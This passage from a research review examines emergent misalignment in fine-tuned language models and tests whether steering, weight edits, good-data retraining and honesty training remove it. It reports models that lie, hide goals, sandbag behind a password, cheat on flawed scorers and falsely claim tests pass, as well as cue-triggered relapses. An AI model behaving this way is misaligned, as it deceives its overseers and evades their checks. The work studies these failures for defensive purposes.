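Drake and Eberstadt conclude that working against the direction helps when the persona is a shortcut for a task like insecure coding, and can backfire when the data are openly harmful. But their successful experiment used ablation on a large model trained with an adapter, while the unsuccessful one used steering on a small model with all its weights trained. Any of these differences could matter as much as the data.

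Nadaf's main experiment suggests that the choice between ablation and steering matters, because he also used bad advice but got the opposite result. He removed his persona subspace from the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct throughout fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size gave 27.5%. Nadaf also trained an adapter rather than every weight, so the training method could still explain some of the difference.

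The narrow behaviour also disappeared. Nadaf's measure of how well the model had learned to give the bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. A developer might welcome that, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The model may have avoided misalignment specifically, or it may have become unable to represent a bad character at all. This measure can't be used to tell which happened, because it comes from the same alignment scores as the misalignment rate and falls automatically when the answers improve.

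Ablation may also work partly because it acts as preventative steering. If a healthy model normally has a component of −2 along *v*, setting it to zero adds 2, which pushes the model toward the bad trait during training. Replacing the component with its normal value instead of zero would separate the effect of this push from the rest of ablation's effect.

### Constraining the weights instead

Nadaf also tried leaving the activations alone and removing the same subspace from the weight gradients, so that the weights he was training could not learn to write into it directly. The misalignment rate was almost unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the constraint, and the model still learned most of the narrow behaviour.

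A likely reason is that the weights can write something outside the subspace that later layers turn into activity inside it. Soligo and colleagues' rank-one adapter seems to have done this. However, the experiments aren't perfectly matched, because Nadaf trained seven kinds of weight matrix in the activation experiment and only two in this one.

He then built a different subspace from where the weights of published misaligned models had changed, and prevented fine-tuning from making changes in it. This made misaligned answers less probable relative to aligned ones, by 0.541 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.149 for a random constraint. But the misalignment rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The constraint also removed more than 60% of the model's measured ability to portray a bad adviser on request, which the random constraint left intact.

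Softer constraints have also worked poorly. Nadaf cites work by Chen and colleagues that penalised movement along a trait direction, but the model learned the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised activity in misalignment latents, but the misalignment returned when they trained on the data a second time. Nadaf reports that it didn't return in his own model, where he removed the subspace completely.

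### What this predicts for honesty

Now suppose that *v* is an honesty direction, the original model has a component of 1 along it, and fitting a set of honest examples requires a component of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the component to 4. Adding 3 units of honesty during training would leave it at 1, so the model would learn nothing from the examples. Adding 5 would leave it at −1, making the model less honest than it was before training. Subtracting 3 would leave it at 7. A developer using this method to teach a model honesty would therefore have to steer it toward dishonesty while training it on honest answers.

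None of these studies tested that prediction. In the closest evidence, Grant and colleagues found that preventative steering also reduced how much optimism a model learned from optimistic data, so the reversal isn't limited to harmful traits. Sycophancy and hallucination also dropped below their original levels on harmless data, so honesty plausibly could too.

The opposite approach, subtracting honesty to teach more of it, has less support. Drake and Eberstadt's medical experiment shows that a model can overcompensate for steering away from a persona, but it doesn't show that the same happens with honesty. An honesty vector may also contain things other than honesty, and a model that compensates for the vector might learn more of those too. The extra honesty might also appear only in the training context. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, most of the evil behaviour that survived preventative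 steering disappeared when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

The prediction matters most for a developer who wants to protect a model's honesty while fine-tuning it on data that may be bad. Suppose the data would lower the honesty component to −2. If the developer added 3 units of honesty during training, the weights would learn −5. The total would still be −2 while the vector was there, so the model would seem no less honest than without steering. Once the vector was removed, the model would be less honest than if the developer had done nothing.

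## Does training on correct or honest data build an honest persona?

Developers can also train a model on good examples instead of changing its activations. This could repair a misaligned model or make an ordinary model more honest. Success at repair is little evidence that the training can build honesty, because a fully repaired GPT-4o would behave like the original, which often lied on MASK.

### Repairing a misaligned model

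Wang and colleagues at OpenAI misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it further on correct answers. After about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code. They call this effect emergent re-alignment.

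The repair was less complete on a broader set of prompts. Every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 training steps, or about 720 examples. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the original field undo the fine-tuning, while good examples from another field mainly stop the misbehaviour from spreading. If so, the model repaired with health advice may have lost the misaligned persona but kept the tendency to write insecure code.

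The choice of good data seems to matter little for the overall misalignment rate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with 12 sets of bad data, then trained each misaligned model on 12 sets of aligned data. Most of the aligned sets left a low misalignment rate, whether or not they were related to the bad data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed the same overall pattern. If nearly any good data works, the examples more likely return the model to the assistant persona it already had than teach it what good behaviour is.

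*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about how fast re-alignment is. In its experiments, as in OpenAI's, a handful of aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but much of that speed came from a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, they could misalign and re-align the models repeatedly. OpenAI used different data, so length may not explain its result. Still, if each new dataset can misalign or re-align a model, re-alignment doesn't seem to give it a lasting good character.

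Herbster and colleagues steered a misaligned Llama toward honesty, and it became more honest but stayed partly misaligned. Re-alignment removes nearly all misaligned answers, but OpenAI's tests don't show whether the repaired model says what it believes.

### Strengthening a model's identity

If fine-tuning on bad data disturbs a model's character, training that reinforces that character might help more than ordinary good data. Arush Tagade and colleagues reported in a 2025 workshop paper that strengthening a model's identity can mitigate and reverse emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with other kinds of harmless training.

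Their method teaches a model to recognise its own writing. Each of the 2,000 examples contains a news article and two summaries, one by the model and one by an older Claude model, and the model has to pick its own. They tested GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, and averaged four measures of misalignment: the eight standard questions, errors on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), a scenario in which the model could disable monitoring, and one in which it could frame a colleague.

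Training GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes raised its average from 0.03 to 0.49. Training it afterwards on self-recognition, correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions brought the average back to between 0.05 and 0.08. Self-recognition left an error rate of 0.25 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for the other three, and it was the least effective of the four in Qwen. Identity training therefore has no clear advantage over ordinary good data for repairing a model.

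The results differed when the good training came before the bad. In GPT-4.1, self-recognition was the only kind of good training that improved all four measures. Training on correct advice beforehand led to more TruthfulQA errors than the bad data caused alone. In Qwen, correct financial and medical advice made the model more vulnerable to later training on risky financial advice. Self-recognition was not always the most protective, but it never made the results substantially worse.

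Tagade and colleagues also trained models on the same summaries with randomly assigned answers. Misalignment increased in both Qwen and Seed, whether this training came before or after the bad data. They take this as evidence that a disturbed identity contributes to emergent misalignment. However, random answers could harm a model for reasons unrelated to identity, and a control with random answers to some other question would help rule that out.

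When asked "Who are you?" 100 times, most of the misaligned models gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more a breakdown of the model's normal character than the adoption of a new one. This fits Costa and Vicente's finding that misaligned models play characters less consistently, but it doesn't fit as well with the models that reliably described themselves as misaligned. Under either interpretation, a model can recognise its own summaries perfectly without being honest.

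Protecting a model much earlier in training is also hard. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models that differed in the text about AI in their pre-training data. One was pre-trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems and started with a lower misalignment rate, but all four became misaligned after further training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Why bad behaviour spreads, and whether good behaviour should

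Re-alignment and emergent misalignment both need surprisingly little data, and the same argument may explain both. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be harmful only on medical questions, or it could learn to be harmful everywhere. We can write the two solutions as changes to its activations:

general: *h′* = *h* + *sv*

narrow: *h′* = *h* + *s g*(*x*)*v*

Here *v* is the misaligned direction, *s* is the size of the shift, and *g*(*x*) is 1 for a medical prompt *x* and 0 for any other. The training data contain only medical prompts, so *g*(*x*) is always 1 and both solutions fit the data equally well. The general solution is simpler because the model only has to move along a direction it already has, whereas the narrow one also requires it to learn *g*.

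Some of OpenAI's experiments support this argument. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, so the model was given no bad answers to copy, only a score for each of its own answers. Rewarding wrong answers in a single field was enough to make it broadly misaligned. Because a score carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

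Other evidence suggests that models often learn the narrow solution first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. This could still fit the argument if a model quickly learns the topic and style of the bad answers, and the persona then helps to reduce the remaining error. But only two of the 12 open models tested became misaligned consistently, so training clearly doesn't always find the general solution.

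For good data, the argument depends on how much the model still has to learn. In a simplified case, a model chooses between a good answer, with probability *p*, and a bad one. If *z* is the log-odds of the good answer, the training error *L* = −log *p* pulls *z* upward with strength

−∂*L*/∂*z* = 1 − *p*

Training on a good answer pulls a model toward it less strongly the more likely the model already was to give it. The pull is 0.9 when the answer's probability is 0.1, but only 0.02 when it is 0.98. Bad fine-tuning makes correct answers less likely, so good examples pull a misaligned model strongly, and the assistant persona it already has is a general way to produce such answers. An ordinary model has little to learn from correct answers to ordinary questions, except perhaps their style.

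On this account, training on correct data should repair a misaligned model but not make it much more honest than it was before it became misaligned. Making it more honest than that would require training on honest answers in situations where it would otherwise lie.

### Narrow ethical data and harmful requests

A model with almost no misalignment has little room to improve, so Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with a very unsafe one in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained Mistral-7B to be helpful but not to refuse anything, and it complied with 92.1% of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench test. They then tested whether good behaviour would spread from a narrow set of examples, the reverse of emergent misalignment.

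They wrote four constitutions, lists of principles for a model to follow. Three represent ethical theories based on virtue, consequences and duty, and the fourth describes an assistant that takes its aims entirely from humans. A much larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite harmful answers. Each training set combined 500 of these rewritten answers with 500 ordinary helpful ones. The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm in the broad sets, while those in the narrow sets all concerned either harassment or illegal acts.

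The table shows the percentage of requests that still got a harmful answer. The last two columns cover kinds of harm the researchers removed from the narrow training data.

| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Chemical and biological requests after harassment only | Misinformation requests after illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 44.3 | 13.3 |
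| Consequences | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| Duty | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 15.2 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.3 | 28.9 |

Before this training, the model complied with 97.6% of the chemical and biological requests and 90.7% of the misinformation requests. So good behaviour spread well beyond the training examples, but the harassment-only models still helped with about a third or more of the chemical and biological requests.

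The training also gave the models different moral views. Del Pinal and colleagues tested whether each model would endorse various ethical statements. The original model sided with duty-based ethics on 63% of the relevant items, compared with 94% to 96% after narrow training on the duty constitution and 32% to 56% after narrow training on the consequences constitution. The researchers argue that the examples must have done more than activate a generic good assistant, since that would have given all the models similar views. But the models may have partly learned each theory's vocabulary, because the rewritten training answers drew on its principles.

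These results don't measure honesty. The judge model counted any refusal as safe, including a refusal to write misinformation, and a model can learn to refuse such requests without becoming more willing to contradict an employer who wants a false figure. The results still show that narrow good data can change a model broadly when the model has a lot to learn, as expected from the argument above.

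### Training on confessions

In the most direct attempt to build honesty, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception. One tells a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults. In half of the training conversations, the user asks whether the model has deceptive goals, and the model discloses its instructions. In the other half, the model has just given false reassurance about something like grinding brakes, and admits this when asked.

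These are situations in which a model might otherwise lie, so they should teach it more than correct answers to ordinary questions would. This fine-tuning method nearly doubled average honesty across the team's five test settings. Three of the settings used models that the team or earlier researchers had trained to lie, and almost any further training might have made those models forget how to lie. To test this, the team also trained them on code, ordinary instructions and web text, which improved honesty much less.

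The gains varied a lot between settings. With the best combination of training and prompting, honesty reached about 80% or more on MASK, on questions where the user hints at a harmful purpose, and in a model that hides an encrypted instruction. The MASK result is the least surprising because the confessions about harmful instructions resemble MASK's scenarios.

A fourth model gave wrong answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The best combination recovered 58% of its full performance, but the wrong answers may not all have been lies. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it pointed out the mistake after 77% of wrong solutions, but also claimed to find one after 40% of correct solutions. Cooney and colleagues found it similarly unclear what many models trained to lie believed.

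The smallest gains came from a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. Honesty training led it to reveal this tendency 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting. This setting is closest to what a developer would want from an honest model, since outsiders can't easily check its goals. However, asking the model four times with an honesty prompt, and counting any honest answer as a success, worked about as well as the best single attempt. It is also unclear how much the model knows about its own goal.

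### A separate honest persona

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues also tried to build an honest persona directly. They trained a model to confess only when a marker in the user's message switched on an honest mode, and hoped that this persona would have the assistant's knowledge without its tendency to lie. This worked no better than ordinary honesty training. The model still sometimes lied in honest mode, and training it to be honest in that mode made the normal assistant more honest too. Giving the honest persona a distinctive style did not clearly separate it from the normal assistant, and neither did also training the normal assistant to lie. In these models, at least, honesty training seems to have changed the existing assistant rather than created a second persona.

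The team also tried steering the model toward dishonesty during honesty training, which should leave it more honest if the reasoning behind preventative steering is right. This method did not beat prompting, while ordinary honesty training was among the best methods they tried. The result is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the honesty vector came from a single pair of prompts and may have been a poor one.

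Lying also spread less than one might expect. When the researchers showed the models their own statements and asked which were false, the models scored 0.82 on average at separating lies from true statements (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Honesty training and prompting raised this only to 0.88. Even models trained to lie about something could often identify those lies when asked in a separate conversation. Training a model to lie can therefore have fairly narrow effects, and training it to be honest may not make it honest in general.

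### Training a candid character

Character training tries to change the assistant more thoroughly. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) starts with about ten first-person statements that describe a character. A larger model answers prompts in that character, and a smaller model learns to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then trains on 10,000 reflections it has written about its new character and 2,000 conversations it has had with itself.

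They gave 11 characters to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The character closest to an honest persona is "flourishing", a candid assistant that tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first. The table shows TruthfulQA accuracy for this character, a loving one and a deliberately misaligned one.

| Model | Original | Candid | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
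| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 35.8% |

The candid character made Qwen clearly less accurate and had little effect on Gemma. Llama's score also dropped, but this could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about one point. The loving character lowered Qwen's score by a similar amount, so candour probably didn't cause Qwen's drop. Training a model to tell hard truths can't teach it facts it doesn't know. The misaligned character lowered accuracy much more in every model, but its constitution explicitly called for plausible advice that misleads people.

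Maiya and colleagues tested how well the characters lasted by telling the models to stop role-playing and answer as their real selves. A classifier then checked whether the answers still matched the intended character. On average, the trained models kept their characters better than models that relied on a system prompt or steering. In another test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then continued the conversation. Here, the reflections and self-conversations raised the classifier's score for staying in character from 0.66–0.84 to 0.86–0.95, where 1 is perfect.

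These tests check whether an answer sounds like the character, not whether the model says what it believes. A model could keep a candid tone and still lie for an employer. Sturgeon and colleagues' character-trained Llama models often defended their characters' false beliefs, so a durable character can also make false claims more persistent.

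## Is the misalignment removed or only suppressed?

A model that stops giving misaligned answers after a repair may have lost whatever produced them, or it may still have it and misbehave again when given the right prompt. Researchers have judged most repairs by the misalignment rate on a few dozen ordinary questions, which can't tell these cases apart. Four further tests can help:

- Add a cue to the prompt, so that it resembles the bad training data.
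- Push the model's activations a short way along the misaligned direction.
- Train the model further, on the bad data or on something else.
- Measure behaviour that the repair did not target, such as lying.

A relapse is weak evidence by itself that the misalignment was only suppressed, because a push or a round of bad training can misalign the original model too. Suppose the original starts to favour misaligned answers at a push of 0.15. A repaired model that does so at 0.05 has kept some effect of its bad training. If it takes a push of 0.15, the model has returned to its original state, and if it takes 0.30, the model has lost some of the original's capacity for misalignment.

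Steering a model during use doesn't remove misalignment, however well it works, because the weights stay the same. Vetter and colleagues cut the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2 by turning up latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf tried to make such a change permanent by editing weights, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and misaligned models trained from it. His edits act on the matrices that write into the residual stream. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span an unwanted subspace, the edited matrix is

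*W′* = *W* − *U*(*U*ᵀ*W*)

It can no longer write anything into that subspace, so the edit is a form of ablation built into the weights.

The edited models did not write any answers. Instead, Nadaf gave them ready-made pairs of answers, one misaligned and one aligned, and computed

margin = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

If the margin rises by 4, the odds of the misaligned answer rise by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55.

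Nadaf tried to remove a model's tendency to be misaligned without removing its ability to portray a villain. Nadaf extracted a direction from the original model by describing the assistant as misaligned or as aligned, then removed the part it shared with the directions for quoting a villain. Removing the rest of the direction from the weights lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 and a similar margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46. The edit therefore reduced the ability to portray villains more than the tendency to be misaligned, although the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

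In another edit, Nadaf took three published misaligned models and removed the part of each fine-tuning weight change that wrote into his persona subspace. Fine-tuning had raised the models' margins by about 30, and the edit lowered them by only 0.03 to 0.15. The removed part made up about 0.3% of the weight change, so the edit left almost all of that change in place.

### The re-injection test

The remaining edit removed the persona subspace from six matrices across 3 of the original chat model's 48 layers. Nadaf then tested whether the edit had made the model harder to misalign. He added the persona direction back to the activations at those three layers, in doses of 0, 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30, and measured the margin on 75 prompts at each dose. He defined the onset as the smallest dose at which the margin was more than 4 above its level at dose zero.

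If the edit had removed the model's capacity for misalignment, the onset would come at a higher dose, or the margin would rise more slowly.

| Model | Direction added | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Direction extracted again after the edit | 76.1 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Random direction | 1.1 | Never reached |

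Both models crossed the threshold somewhere between doses of 0.075 and 0.15, so the test could have missed a small difference in onset. The margin rose 1.21 times as fast in the edited model (interval 1.12 to 1.37), which is better evidence that the edit gave no protection.

The misalignment might have moved to a new direction after the edit, which would make pushing along the old one a poor test. To check, Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model. About 97% of the direction he found at each layer lay inside the subspace he had cleared, and its cosine with the original direction was about 0.99.

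This could have happened without the edited weights changing back, because the other 45 layers also write into the residual stream and nothing stopped them from using the cleared subspace. The later layers that read from that subspace were also unchanged, which may be why adding the direction by hand worked as well as before. A more thorough edit would have to change those layers too.

The test has other limits. The edited model had never been misaligned, so the result concerns the original model's capacity for misalignment, not whether a repaired model would relapse. The result is also based on the probabilities of fixed answers, and nobody has checked what the edited model writes. All three edits used the same operation on the same kind of matrix in models of one size and family, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single result. Nadaf also never tried editing the other subspace,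 which he had constrained during training.

He also gave the edited model a prompt that presented bad behaviour as expected, without adding any direction. The margin rose, but his main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether it crossed the onset threshold, so we can't tell from this result whether a cue brings the misalignment back.

### Common fixes that leave a trigger

Dubiński and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about cues. They tested three common fixes: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and changing the training prompts to make the bad behaviour seem acceptable. All three made models look well behaved on standard questions, but the models gave misaligned answers again when questions resembled the training data.

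One test of mixing used recipes that contained poison only if the dish contained fish. GPT-4o trained on a set with 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. On three versions of those questions with a seaside or fishing theme, between 1.4% and 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA did not drop, so the model hadn't simply become less accurate.

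Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. The cue in this case was a system prompt that asked for the answer in a code-like format.

| Model and fix | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mix | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mix | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code in the mix | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
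| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code in the mix | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |

Training on good data afterwards left far less misalignment than mixing did. The three models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, and only about ten of those 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned. The repair was still incomplete, because the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

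A small extension of the earlier formulas for general and narrow misalignment may explain the difference. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by an amount that depends partly on the prompt:

*h′* = *h* + (*s*₀ + *s*₁*g*(*x*))*v*

Here *g*(*x*) is 1 when the prompt resembles the bad data and 0 otherwise. If fitting the bad examples takes a shift of 4, then *s*₀ + *s*₁ must equal 4. Good examples on other subjects require *s*₀ to be 0, so a model that trains on both together has to learn a trigger, *s*₁ = 4. A model that trains only on bad data might settle on *s*₀ = 3 and *s*₁ = 1. Training on good data afterwards would bring *s*₀ down to 0 and leave a weaker trigger, *s*₁ = 1. Dubiński and colleagues propose a similar split between unconditional and conditional misalignment, though they don't put it in these terms.

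Chat questions may also miss misbehaviour that remains in other kinds of work. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

### When a request for truth acts as a cue

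Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the bad training examples, such as telling the model to be malicious, so that the bad behaviour is expected. Fitting the examples then requires less change to the model's character. Drake and Eberstadt used this method on insecure code and lowered the misalignment rate from 4.75% to zero.

Dubiński and colleagues used the same kind of instruction when training GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then tested the model with other system prompts. Prompts that only asked the model to be truthful brought out misaligned answers, but they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code. Up to 31% of the inoculated model's answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt. In a separate experiment, inoculation suppressed a dictator's persona, but even instructions with the opposite meaning to the training prompt could bring it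 back.

Another dataset from the same paper consisted of confident wrong answers to trivia questions. The training instruction was to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully. When tested with the same instruction, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, which are not trivia. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under a similar instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind the wrong answers, perhaps because the reasoning gave a harmless explanation for them.

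These two changes bring the experiments closer to the reinforcement learning that companies use, where models learn from their own answers and reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in that kind of training. A version that rewrote the prompts afterwards and then fine-tuned on the results worked less well, especially on agent tasks, so the success of inoculation depends on the training method.

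### Finding and weakening the triggers

Developers who know what the bad data looked like can search for triggers systematically. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when its activations are closer to those on the training prompt. Activation similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did. This result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour falls with distance from the training data. However, the measure is of little help to someone who doesn't know which training examples were bad.

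*ContextLift* (2026) tries to weaken the triggers. In models trained on bad security, legal or medical advice, 34% to 38% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. Mixing in general safety examples reduced this to between 1.9% and 5.6%. But adding one sentence about the subject of the bad advice raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine.

The proposed fix adds copies of the safety examples, each with a sentence of context taken from other training data. This trains the model to behave well in contexts that would otherwise activate the trigger. Copies without the extra sentence didn't help. The fix reduced misalignment under the cue but did not eliminate it, and the models still gave bad advice to 93% to 99% of direct questions on the subject. The fix usefully narrows the trigger but doesn't remove the misbehaviour.

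### A trigger created by good data

Good training data can also create a trigger by accident. In a small independent experiment from August 2026, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 helpful conversations, with no deliberately bad data. Qwen's software automatically inserted its default system prompt, which names the model and its developer, into every example.

The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the identifying sentence in the system prompt and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave none in either case. Two more training runs showed the same pattern, with gaps of 3.7 and 4.2 percentage points.

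The effect is small and depends heavily on the choice of questions. On the eight standard questions, the average gap was 0.04 points. Almost all of the effect came from 18 practical-advice questions written by the researcher, and three questions accounted for nearly half of it. The identifying sentence also made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so fewer answers counted toward the rate. With incoherent answers included, the rates were 3.5% and 1.9%.

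The cause is uncertain too. The conversations may have contained some mildly harmful replies, or the extra training may have undone some of Qwen's earlier safety training. Training for equally long on carefully checked data would help distinguish these explanations. For now, the experiment is a reason to test a repaired model with the exact system prompt from its training, as well as without one.

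### Continued training and other behaviours

Continued training can also make a fix fail, as it did with the penalty on misalignment latents in *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026). The penalty's success also depended on covering enough latents at once. Suppression improved sharply when the penalty covered 13 latents instead of 10, although penalising only the three extra ones had little effect. This suggests that training can work around a constraint that covers too few of the available directions.

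The repaired model in *An Emergent Mirage* seemed immune to a second round of training on bad financial advice, but the immunity disappeared once the researchers evened out the response lengths. This shows that the repair gave no lasting protection. It doesn't show that some misalignment remained, because the original model had no immunity either. A better test for remaining misalignment would be whether the repaired model needs fewer bad examples to become misaligned than the original did.

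Some of the most careful studies of repair leave these questions open. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary conversations, which raised its misalignment rate to 28.5%. He then trained it for 107 more steps on one of three datasets. Corrected versions of the bad answers lowered the rate to 2.4%, and correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5%. The same amount of general conversation lowered it only to 14.9%. He did not test the repaired models on cues that resembled the bad data, or check whether the repair survived further training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* made a broader comparison of aligned datasets but likewise relied on a single set of general questions.

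Epifano also shows that developers who check only the usual misalignment rate can miss learned cheating. He trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks with flawed scoring, and its average cheating score rose from 20.9 to 63.5 out of 100. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples before training left the cheating score unchanged, while replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21 points. The misalignment rate stayed between 0.8% and 1.4% across all versions of this experiment.

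### What robust honesty would also require

A model could pass every test for leftover misalignment and still be no more honest than an ordinary chat model, which often lies under pressure. Showing that a model is robustly honest would require evidence from at least four more kinds of test.

The model should state what it believes even when a user or employer would prefer a different answer, which is what MASK tests. It should also report accurately on agent work, where the task itself can create pressure to lie. An agent that can't get a program to pass its tests might claim that the program passes, though nobody asked it to lie. OpenAI's cheating GPT-4o made similar false claims when it lacked the tools for a task.

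Developers need to test separately whether a repaired model is honest about its own conduct, because they may have no other record of what it did or why. Asking the model whether it is still misaligned is not enough, since some of Weckauff and colleagues' misaligned models described themselves as aligned. Tests like AuditBench are more informative because the developers know the hidden behaviour in advance.

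Finally, the honesty should survive later fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' models became less honest when only a small share of their fine-tuning data was bad medical advice, so a little bad data might also undo honesty training.

The table shows how the main interventions did on these tests. An intervention passes on ordinary questions if the misalignment rate is no more than a few percent, and under pressure to lie if the honesty score is clearly higher than before the intervention. A dash means the studies don't report running that test.

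| Intervention | Ordinary questions | Cue | Push along the direction | More bad training | Pressure to lie | Agent work | Own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with SAE latents during use | Passed | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Honesty steering during use | Failed | – | – | – | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Projecting out the persona subspace during training | Passed | – | – | Passed | – | – | – |
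| Penalising misalignment latents during training | Passed | – | – | Failed | – | – | – |
| Editing weights after training | – | Unclear | Failed | – | – | – | – |
| Mixing good data with bad | Passed | Failed | – | – | – | – | – |
| Training on good data afterwards | Passed | Failed | – | Failed | – | Failed | – |
| Inoculation prompting | Passed | Failed | – | – | – | Mixed | – |
| Training on confessions | – | – | – | – | Passed | – | Failed |

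Some rows combine experiments on different models, so the results in a row don't necessarily all come from one model. Honesty steering fails on ordinary questions because the financial model still gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of them. The honesty steering results on agent work and on the model's own conduct come from different teams that used different directions. The projection passes the test of more bad training only while it stays in place, and nobody has reported what happens if training on bad data continues without it. Training on confessions fails the last test because the model with a hidden goal usually kept it hidden.

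Neither the interventions that passed the pressure test nor those that failed the test with cues have results on the other test. This gap matters because the tests may interact. A system prompt that asks for honest answers is one of the easiest ways to make a model more honest, but requests for truthfulness were among the prompts that brought out misalignment in the inoculated GPT-4.1. Running MASK on that model with and without such a request would show whether the request makes it more or less honest.
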